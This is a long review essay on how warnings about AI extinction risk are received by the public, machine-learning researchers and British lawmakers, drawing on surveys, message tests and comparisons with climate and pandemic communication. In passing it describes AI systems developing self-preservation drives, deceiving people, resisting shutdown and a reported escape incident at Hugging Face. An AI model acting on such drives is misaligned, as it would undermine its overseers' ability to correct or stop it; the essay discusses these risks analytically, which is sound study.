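Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to keep catastrophe in mind. They argue that public anger about a specific harm can produce laws that also help with other harms. After teenagers killed themselves following long conversations with chatbots, for example, a government might require companies to test their systems before release, submit to outside audits, accept legal liability and protect whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. They compare this to how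 separate worries about air, wildlife and energy became a single environmental cause.

They call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction, and admit that a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots. It could also provoke the industry into dismissing the whole subject as a moral panic.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Public concern about the death of Molly Russell, a girl whose father blamed her death on harmful Instagram material, helped to produce the law, which ministers have since extended to AI chatbots. But the law still deals with harm to users of online services, so it doesn't show that a child safety law can grow into control of superintelligence, a step the post acknowledges is unproven.

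The post's example from California may support the other side. In 2025 the state passed a law on companion chatbots and another, SB 53, that makes leading developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The governor had vetoed a stronger bill on the most advanced AI the year before, so legislators were already working on catastrophic risk before the chatbot law passed. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws on advanced AI, so lawmakers can evidently act on catastrophic risk without a mass movement.

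How useful this strategy is depends on which laws a campaigner wants. Testing and incident reporting would help with both chatbots and more dangerous systems, though a test for whether a chatbot encourages self-harm won't show whether a model can break out of its test environment. People who want a worldwide halt to superintelligence get much less from this strategy, because protecting children doesn't require one.

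### The case for stating it plainly

Yudkowsky and Soares do want a halt. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares calls it "too clever by half" to talk about jobs or data centres' water use instead. He thinks people notice when campaigners make arguments they privately consider secondary, and conclude that the campaigners are confused or hiding something. He also doubts there is time to lead the public gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence, and in his experience the caution is unnecessary. He recalls dinners where other guests raised AI-assisted terrorism and an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI wiping everyone out, perhaps within three years. But officials who go to dinners about AI probably worry about it more than most.

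ControlAI, a non-profit, has tried the direct approach on a larger scale. Gabriel Alfour, who devised its plan, writes in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026) that experts told him politicians couldn't hear about extinction and advised him to stick to current issues. In just over a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 signed its statement. It also says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament.

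One commenter counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories. He looked up five of them and found that just one had spoken about the dangers of superintelligence. He also pointed out that 33 MPs had signed a motion about the risks of chatbots, especially to children. The statement is easy to sign, since an MP who thinks extinction very unlikely could agree with most of it. It reports that scientists and company leaders have called extinction a priority, praises specialised AI, and asks for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Alfour replied that he was answering the experts who had called the subject impossible to raise. The signatures show he was right about that, but they don't show that his approach achieves more than talking about chatbots would.

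Longer explanations can also persuade ordinary people, at least for a while. At the Harvard event, Kestin and Soares found that the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, though these people had chosen to come. Of the 25 people in Wilson's pilot who read about the child who inherits a company, 13 became moderately or much more concerned. A MaxDiff test presents each message in a sentence or two alongside three others, which favors familiar worries over arguments people have never heard. Circumstances matter too. The Coxon resignation, which Fortune (2026) counted as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at leading labs since 2023, drew far more attention than a message test from the previous autumn would have suggested.

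Andrew Ng, who once joked about overpopulation on Mars, supports Soares's point about honesty. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them, but objects to groups that survey the public for whatever message will turn people against AI. He thinks people already greatly overestimate the environmental damage from data centres, and environmental harm was the most effective message in the British trial. A message test measures what moves people, and an exaggerated claim may move them more than an accurate one.

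Trippenbach and colleagues consider the everyday harms real, so they aren't recommending dishonesty. An accusation of dishonesty fits campaigners who don't believe in the harm they talk about, or who hide why they care. ControlAI has faced that accusation over a past campaign against deepfakes, which a commenter on Alfour's post suspected was really meant to slow AI down. Alfour defended the campaign's claims. The commenter shares ControlAI's fear of extinction, so opponents would probably make more of the suspicion.

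Stating the risk of extinction plainly can also put people off. Another commenter, on the post about first sentences, thinks the risk is massively overblown and would never join a movement focused only on extinction risk, but would join one that dealt with harms already visible.

### Starting with jobs and ending with extinction

The Engagious focus groups came closest to testing a message that combines present harms with catastrophe. The researchers expected that opening a script with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, could win trust that would help introduce catastrophe. The July script failed with conservatives, so concern about present harms did not by itself lead to concern about catastrophe.

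The more persuasive August script began with present harms, then covered the Hugging Face break-in, future harms and, finally, specific rules. Engagious now recommends that order for men and women of both political leanings. It played the whole sequence to its August groups, so the result doesn't show whether the opening about jobs and children contributed anything. Testing a version that began with the break-in would show whether it did.

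## Studies of AI researchers and other informed audiences

Most people in the message tests knew little about how AI works. Researchers who build it, and lawmakers who have been briefed on its dangers, might dismiss warnings for different reasons. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, partly because some people worried about superintelligence while others ignored it or considered it science fiction. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after machines reached a high level of general ability.

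### What machine-learning researchers like to read

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns tested which introductions to AI risk machine-learning researchers liked. They chose 28 people at random from those who had published at three leading conferences. Participants rated several essays and a recorded talk from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Essays by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, received the highest ratings. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which people already worried about AI tend to admire, received the lowest. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical argument, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk.

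Readers of these results pointed out that liking an essay is different from being persuaded by it. Steinhardt makes no explicit claim about existential risk in the winning essays and barely mentions alignment, so a researcher could enjoy them and carry on as before. One reader thought an article that wasn't about AI risk could have won.

But Gates's own talk, which tied for second place, was entirely about alignment and existential risk. It described interviews with researchers similar to the participants, so Gates could address their likely objections. Its success is evidence against the idea that the subject itself puts researchers off. However, participants may have favored the talk because they knew Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them.

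### Which steps of the argument researchers accept

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a much larger survey, conducted in October 2023, of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%, and about 58% put it at 5% or more. Yet 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. If the groups answering each question were typical of the researchers surveyed, at least one in eight believed both that these concerns come mostly from misunderstanding and that the chance of such an outcome is 5% or more.

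Respondents accepted the premises of the misspecification framing more readily than those of the indifference framing. About 82% thought it likely that at least some AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Some respondents also read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for, not what you want, and 54% of them called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. The indifference framing depends on AI taking actions to gain power, which respondents thought the least likely of the 11 traits they considered for 2043. It was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

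The comparison between the two warnings is uneven because respondents received no summary of the case for power-seeking. Respondents could also think a problem important without believing it could kill everyone, and most respondents did not think it more valuable to work on alignment now than on other problems in AI. Still, a warning for this audience could begin with badly specified goals and explain more carefully why a system would seek power.

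The survey also happened to test the effect of wording, because each respondent was randomly given one of several similar questions. The median answer was 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or a comparable loss of human power, and 10% for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The averages were 16% and 19%, a gap that would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 surveys. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Naming a mechanism made catastrophe seem more likely to AI researchers, much as adding a motive did to the students who judged Mr P.

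Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and regretted it, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* to talk of human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. He thought such vagueness drew attention away from more urgent problems. Two years later, Ball and Marcus criticised Coxon for the same lack of a mechanism. Grace, who leads the survey, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ* as evidence against the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. She doesn't present the researchers' percentages as reliable forecasts.

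Only 15% of the people invited answered, so worried researchers may be overrepresented. But the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. The figure therefore doesn't depend on a few enthusiasts, but it is now three years old.

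### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these numbers. He surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. People who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People with the opposite view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, think that advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

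| Statement | Share of all experts who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
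| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The two views are tendencies rather than separate camps. On most of these statements, the average academic was close to 3, the middle of the scale. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. It is reasonable to hold both opinions, just as an engineer can take fire precautions seriously and still think a particular campaigner exaggerates the danger of fire.

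People who see AI as a tool have grounds to reject warnings about both malicious and indifferent AI, since a tool neither hates people nor pursues anything at their expense. They have much less reason to reject a warning about careless companies. One of Field's respondents thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than evil AI. Another believed that harm would come from slow damage to society, such as fake news and growing inequality, rather than from a rogue system.

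Field also published some answers to an open question about the biggest misconception in the debate. One expert, like a few of the public doubters, connected the worry with films, naming the idea that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Others named the belief that AI can simply be turned off, or that present methods lead to general AI. Field selected these answers, so it's unclear how common each view was.

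### Whether doubt comes from unfamiliarity

Field attributes much of the doubt to experts not having read the literature on AI safety. He asked them about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The indifference framing rests on this idea. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well.) Experts who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

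However, experts can accept the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. About half expected self-preservation drives, its best-known example, to emerge in advanced AI. By the same measure, 43% also barely knew empirical risk minimisation, a standard term in their own subject for what most machine-learning systems do when they learn from data.

The relationship is also weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with calling the risks overstated, so the two share about 5% of their variation (the correlation squared). The share was 9% for the belief that people can always switch AI off and under 1% for the statement that researchers should be concerned.

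Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that reading about AI risk removes doubt, because people who are already worried may read more about it. The sample also included AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship through which Field ran the study. They know the vocabulary from their work, and many probably chose that work because they were worried.

A few safety researchers in a sample can make a large difference. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Suppose the first group had 20 people, three of whom agreed. If seven were safety researchers and none of those seven agreed, excluding them would raise the share to 23% and shrink the gap from 26 points to 18. With only 13 people left in the group, that gap could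 easily be chance.

Random assignment avoids these problems, and Field used it. He had each participant read an extract by Russell on alignment, a well-known warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but none of the four readings produced a significant shift. Some readers of the forecasts objected that trends on a graph don't have to continue, and one noted that Moore's law would eventually require impossibly small transistors. These readers could easily imagine exponential growth but doubted that it would last.

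Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, about 22 for each reading. With groups that small, the margin of error on the difference between two readings is roughly 0.7 points on the five-point scale if only the answers given afterwards are compared, and somewhat smaller if the answers given beforehand are used too. Field's experiment could therefore have missed a useful effect, though not a large one. It also tested less than five minutes of reading, which is far less than it takes to know a literature.

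The Harvard event in March 2026 lasted more than an hour. Kestin and Soares reported that the audience's median p(doom) rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median only moved from one range to the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The event had no control group, and its audience had chosen to come. Researchers' median answer to a nearly identical question in 2023 was 5%.

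Before the talk, people who had read a lot about AI risk gave much the same estimates as people who had read little, whereas one would expect their estimates to be higher if familiarity produced concern. Afterwards, newcomers were the most likely to raise their estimates. Of the people with moderate knowledge, 39% did so, compared with 22% of those who knew a great deal and none of the self-described experts. The less familiar people ended up more worried than the more familiar ones, the reverse of Field's correlation.

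These findings fit a modest version of Field's claim. The arguments can still sway people who haven't heard them, at least briefly, while people who know the subject have mostly made up their minds. If so, some experts doubt the danger because they haven't encountered the case for it, but teaching the rest more vocabulary won't change their views much. The 2023 survey gives mixed evidence. Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median estimate as the whole group, but those who had thought more did seem to give higher estimates, and the survey doesn't show whether the thinking or the worry came first.

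### Laboratories and universities

Doubt also depends on where a researcher works. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people at leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked about an intelligence explosion, a scenario in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones, faster each time. Of the 25, 20 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though the scenario would sound like science fiction to many outsiders. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself in this way.

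Those proportions don't apply to the profession as a whole. The interviewers invited 182 people, found several through publications on this subject, and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The differences between the people they interviewed are more informative. Staff at AI companies said they discussed the scenario regularly and their managers encouraged it. A doctoral student said that raising it at a university meant risking being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One company researcher had the impression that academics couldn't talk about it for fear of losing funding. A professor said that in academia "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough".

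Participants offered several explanations for the divide. Company staff had watched old objections fail one after another as their own systems improved. People who believed in rapid progress were also more likely to leave a university for a company. And sceptics noted that companies answer to investors, who reward bold claims that academic reviewers would punish. An outsider therefore can't tell whether company researchers worry more than professors because they are better informed, because they were always inclined to worry, or because they have picked up their employer's habits.

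Later events can settle some of this disagreement. One company researcher proposed tracking the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At the time of the interviews, participants put this at one or two hours, and the researcher guessed that 40 hours was about five doublings away, at one doubling every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks, slightly ahead of that schedule. This supports the companies' view of the pace, but it is less relevant to the main academic objection, that AI would become good at carrying out research long before it had ideas worth researching. Fifteen of the 25 participants drew some version of that distinction.

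Hardly anyone in the interviews seems to have feared a hostile machine. In 18 interviews the worry was that automated research would make every other AI danger worse, and in 17 it was that laws and institutions would fall behind. These worries are close to the arguments about catastrophic tools and about speed, which did best with the American public in the AI Impacts poll. The fears of informed and uninformed people may be more like each other than like those in the films.

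The scenario has since become more respectable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., September 2026) is about this scenario, and its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Their co-authorship can't show how many of their colleagues agree, but it makes the scenario harder to dismiss as "crackpot", including at the universities where several of them teach.

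### British lawmakers

Members of parliament know less about AI than researchers do, but some have heard the extinction argument in person and had the chance to question it. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the first 70 or so meetings Leticia García Martínez held with them for ControlAI. About 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually from using a chatbot for simple tasks. One parliamentary assistant told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

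Their other objections were more about people than machines. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any product that posed an unacceptable risk. Others thought the cause was hopeless because governments hadn't managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. Some did assume that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its makers. García Martínez recommends correcting this before making the main point, by explaining that a system may simply work out that its developers' plan doesn't serve its own goals. This uses the indifference framing as a clarification, which is also how Wilson found it useful in conversation.

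In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026), she adds that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI to deceive people or resist being shut down. She noticed little difference between the parties. A background in computing or experience with problems that require countries to cooperate mattered more.

When ControlAI first showed its statement to some MPs and their staff, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, as were the experts who had advised ControlAI to stick to current issues. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza and another member of a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026. Nearly half of the lawmakers who had not already signed did so after a meeting, up from a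 third in García Martínez's first account.

That rate covers only people who agreed to a meeting, and the signatories make up about 9% of all British parliamentarians. ControlAI also didn't try a milder message, such as a briefing on chatbots and children, on a second group of lawmakers, so nobody knows whether it would have won more signatures. lgonza instead compares the campaign with eight others. The most similar, Zero Hour, won the support of about 45 parliamentarians a year for a climate bill, and ControlAI gained signatures about twice as fast. The comparison is fair evidence that a small team can get lawmakers' attention for a strange subject. It doesn't show how much of the success came from the wording and how much from the team's persistence, and García Martínez herself credits relentless follow-up emails.

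Some lawmakers have gone further than signing. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, as leading the effort there. In March 2026, 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who drafted it, has also introduced a bill by ControlAI to prevent the development of superintelligence, although Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type rarely become law. Ministers control most legislation, and lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI.

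### The standing of the messenger

García Martínez starts with the 2023 extinction statement and hands over the list of people who signed it. Parliamentarians read the names, and one remarked that even Bill Gates was there. She doesn't open by saying that AI could kill everyone, because listeners naturally ask "How so?" and she thinks a campaigner lacks the authority to answer convincingly. If they suspect the company bosses of hype, she points to Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and to employees who risked losing millions of dollars in shares.

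With the American public, by contrast, the appeal to expert opinion did worst of the arguments AI Impacts tested, probably because the experts' estimate was lower than most people's own. Lawmakers see the experts' names but no estimate, and they can cite those experts when they have to defend their signature to voters and colleagues, which ordinary readers don't have to do.

Researchers also care who is making the argument. Those in the 2022 pilot asked to hear from people in their own field. Participants in Field's study found Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, the most convincing of the four writers. Neither result separates the effect of the author from that of the text, because the researchers' essays were also more technical and less speculative. One reader of the 2022 results suggested testing this by printing the same essays under different names. Gates agreed that status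 probably mattered but doubted that there would be enough time, money or access to researchers to run the test.

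## What climate change, pandemics and other risks show

Researchers have studied warnings about climate change and disease for much longer than warnings about AI, and in studies with many more participants. One climate experiment had 59,440 participants, more than five times as many as Hoes and Gilardi's three AI experiments combined, so it could detect much smaller effects. With older risks, researchers can also see what happened after the warnings.

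### Fear, and something to do about it

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behavior by stressing the harm they will suffer if they ignore its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. About four in five of the samples concerned health. In each study, one group received a more frightening message than the other.

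On average, people who received the more frightening message moved 0.29 standard deviations closer to the attitudes, intentions or behaviour it recommended. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in that group was ahead of about 61% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected with no effect.

The effect of fear-based messages was about twice as large (0.43 compared with 0.21) when they assured people that they could do what was recommended, or that doing it would work. Messages without this assurance still had a positive effect, although some theories predict that they backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, audience or recommended action for which fear backfired on average. However, results varied much more between samples than chance would explain, and in some samples the effect was negative. Messages with and without the assurance also mostly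 came from different studies, so other differences between those studies could explain part of the gap.

Someone warning a smoker about cancer can advise him to quit, but someone warning about superintelligence has no comparable advice to give, because nobody can make it safer alone. Campaigners can honestly assure people instead that a particular law would reduce the danger and that enough letters could get it passed. Roniger's hopeful article about AI may have worked by giving this kind of assurance. Fear appeals worked about twice as well for actions people take once, such as getting a vaccination, as for habits they have to keep up. If that applies to politics, campaigners should ask a newcomer for one letter before asking for a lifelong commitment.

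Highly frightening messages didn't seem to work better than moderately frightening ones. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, the difference was −0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.29 either way. Mentioning death, as messages did in 89 of the 248 samples, made no reliable difference either. Terror management theory predicts that such messages should work worse when they ask people to give up something that supports their self-esteem. The results were in that direction, but could have been due to chance. This is further evidence against the idea that people reject warnings about AI because of the word "dies".

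Some people already expect the world to end. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which people's beliefs about the apocalypse predicted whether they wanted to prevent or ignore dangers such as climate change and AI. Someone who expects a religious prophecy to come true may believe a warning and still see no reason to act on it.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long-running dispute over whether fear appeals work, in which some researchers hold that they do so only in very rare cases. The dispute is hard to settle partly because most experiments measure what people think or intend rather than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one study that had measured behaviour. In that study, researchers used a flipchart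 about tetanus with or without frightening material, and the same proportion of people got vaccinated either way.

### Dire climate messages and a just world

The best-known evidence that frightening people about a global danger can backfire comes from Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). Many people believe that the world is basically fair and stable. Feinberg and Willer reasoned that a story about innocent people suffering threatens this belief, and that people can protect it by doubting the story.

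In the first experiment, 97 students read a news article about global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Global Warming Warnings Can Backfire*, students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical, while those who read about solutions became more open to believing in global warming. The second experiment, described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, had 45 participants. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" to strengthen their belief in a just world, and the other half unscrambled sentences with the opposite meaning. Everyone then watched a video of children in danger. Those who had unscrambled the just-world sentences were more sceptical about global warming and less willing to cut their own emissions.

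An experiment with about 22 people in each half has a good chance of detecting only differences of 0.8 standard deviations or more, almost three times the average effect of a fear appeal. Striking results published from small studies are often exaggerated or due to chance. Psychologists have also failed to reproduce many other findings from experiments that had people unscramble sentences. In 2021 Willer and Feinberg themselves joined a team that called the original studies underpowered, meaning too small. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) proposed repeating the work with 6,860 people.

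Other famous climate messages have also done worse in larger tests. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in *A Registered Report Megastudy on the Persuasiveness of the Most-Cited Climate Messages* that five replication studies with 3,216 participants found limited evidence for three highly cited strategies. They then tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by one to four percentage points, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. None increased donations to environmental causes.

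The opposite claim, that frightening people about the climate works, is also in doubt. In 2018 researchers found that a threatening message made young adults see more risk and feel readier for activism. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, by Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, describes how the same team repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample. *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, reports that these effects did not appear the second time. Campaigners on AI therefore shouldn't cite climate research as proof that talk of doom either drives people away or wins them over.

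### Giving a different reason for the same policy

Advice to talk about jobs instead of extinction closely resembles advice often given in climate politics, to present emission cuts as a source of jobs or better health. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, tested this advice in two experiments with 1,664 Americans. Participants read a case for climate policy based on reducing climate risks, helping the economy, building communities or protecting health. Researchers measured their support for government policy, their own intentions and their willingness to act as citizens.

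The reason people read made no consistent difference to any of the three. It didn't help with climate sceptics either, whom an earlier study had suggested it would win over. The larger effects among sceptics were negative, but could have been due to chance.

Bernauer and McGrath think the main reason one more paragraph changes little in climate experiments is that people have already heard many competing arguments about the climate. They suggest that framing may still work on people who know little about an issue or have mixed feelings about it. Many more people are in that position with AI than with climate change. Framing effects could therefore be larger in experiments on AI, but they should shrink as people hear more of the debate and political parties take sides.

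Their advice was to keep talking mainly about climate risk, because time, money and public attention are limited and nobody had shown that the alternatives worked better. Soares similarly argues for stating the risk of extinction plainly. But most of the public already agreed with climate campaigners about the basic facts, and people who warn about extinction from AI lack that agreement.

### Eleven messages in 63 countries

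*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 59,440 participants. The researchers asked experts for promising ways to change minds about the climate and chose 11 to test. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the 11 or to a control group, which read a literary passage. Participants then answered questions about belief, policy and sharing information, and could do a tedious task to have real trees planted.

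| What the researchers measured | Most successful message | Change compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change, from 0 to 100 | Making climate change feel closer | +2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies, from 0 to 100 | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share a climate fact on social media | A "doom and gloom" message | +12.1 percentage points |
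| Trees planted by doing the task | None | Several messages reduced it |

Resilience, an environmental website, reprinted part of the doom message, including a line telling readers that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Judged by sharing alone, the message was the most effective by a wide margin. But it reduced support for climate policy among people with low or moderate belief in climate change, and it reduced tree planting.

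The result from Vlasceanu and colleagues is evidence that messages can backfire, but weaker evidence than it first appears. The researchers didn't ask people what they believed before the messages, so they had to estimate it with a statistical model. Average belief in climate change was also high, at about 86 out of 100, which left relatively few doubters to study. For AI, doubters are a large share of the audience, so a message that annoys them could do more damage.

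The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to get through, so participants may have been tired and had less patience for the task. When the researchers adjusted for time, five messages increased planting. They also considered that a frightening message might make one person's trees seem pointless.

In a linked study, academics predicted these effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group predicted the effects on tree planting better than a simple rule that nothing would work. This is a reason to distrust confident advice about how to talk about AI, including from experts.

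Messages about collective action have done better. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and measured actions such as joining a climate group or writing to a member of Congress, in letters the researchers delivered. The most consistently effective message gave examples of successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's work towards the Inflation Reduction Act, and added that taking part makes people happier. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Campaigners on AI have fewer victories to cite, though California's SB 53 might be one.

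### What pandemic warnings achieved before 2020

Officials rarely dismissed pandemics as science fiction, because the influenza of 1918 had killed tens of millions of people. In 2005 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for another influenza pandemic. Britain put pandemic influenza at the top of its national register of risks. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert panel set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people.

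Warnings about pandemics led to plans, stockpiles and research. Scientists who had worked on vaccines against MERS, a related coronavirus, could design Covid-19 vaccines very quickly. But governments prepared unevenly. Months before Covid-19 appeared, an international index of readiness ranked the United States first in the world and Britain second. Yet the United States had never properly replaced the roughly 85 million protective masks it handed out from its stockpile in 2009, and Britain's Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic because its plans assumed influenza.

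The pandemic case shows that officials can believe a warning, repeat it in their own documents and still let the masks run out. Disbelief may therefore not be the main obstacle to acting on AI warnings, as people who give them sometimes assume. Similarly, in opinion polls, many Americans see a serious risk from AI, but few vote on it.

### The charge of exaggeration after 2009

The WHO declared an influenza pandemic in June 2009. Governments bought large quantities of vaccine, and the disease turned out to be mild for most people. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body, accused the WHO and governments of wasting public money and frightening people without good reason. Journalists also reported that vaccine makers had paid some of the WHO's advisers. In 2011 an independent committee led by the physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that companies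 had influenced the WHO's decisions, and warned that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic.

The charge rested partly on the WHO's count of about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths, which was too low. Researchers later estimated that the virus had killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. That was still far fewer than many people had feared.

Public trust in vaccination fell in France after the false alarm over swine flu in 2009. The government had ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated only about 6 million people, and comedians mocked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot. In the country's regular health survey, the share of adults who opposed vaccination rose from about 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010, though the survey doesn't separate reactions to the false alarm from worries about side effects. The state's stock of surgical masks also shrank, from around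 a billion to under 120 million by early 2020, though officials had other reasons to cut it, including cost and expiry dates. When Covid-19 arrived, some people who had mocked Bachelot praised her foresight.

### How people received early warnings about Covid-19

On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat that patients had an illness like SARS, which had killed hundreds of people in 2003. Police made him sign a statement saying his comments were untrue. He died of Covid-19 the following February. In the United States, Nancy Messonnier of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said on 25 February that disruption to daily life might be severe. Share prices fell, Trump was furious, and she soon stopped appearing at public briefings.

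Critics mostly accused people who warned about the coronavirus of panic, and compared the disease with ordinary flu. On 9 March 2020 Trump pointed out that flu had killed 37,000 Americans the previous year without anything shutting down, while the coronavirus had killed 22. The figures were right, but by the end of April the American toll from the coronavirus was above 60,000, having doubled about every four and a half days. Many of the doubters in the Rethink Priorities survey judged the danger from AI in the same way, by its current size.

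Overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy did more than any argument to end the comparison of Covid with flu. Other countries could see what was coming a week or two ahead and could use daily case counts to track how fast it was approaching. AI has a partial equivalent in METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete, which doubles every few months. Unlike case counts, though, these measure what AI can do rather than the harm itself. The Hugging Face escape was closer to an early case, but it was small and disputed.

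Once a real pandemic had begun, its resemblance to a film didn't hurt efforts to respond to it. *Contagion*, a 2011 thriller about a pandemic, became popular again in early 2020. Matt Hancock, then Britain's health secretary, later said that the film had influenced his approach to vaccines because it shows people fighting over who gets them first.

### Whether false alarms reduce later belief

Evidence on the effects of false alarms comes mainly from weather warnings, and it is mixed. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where false alarms had been more common. A typical difference in false-alarm rates between places was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. In the summer of 1996, people in South Carolina were ordered to evacuate for two hurricanes that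 both missed. But the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the first false alarm had little effect on who left for the second.

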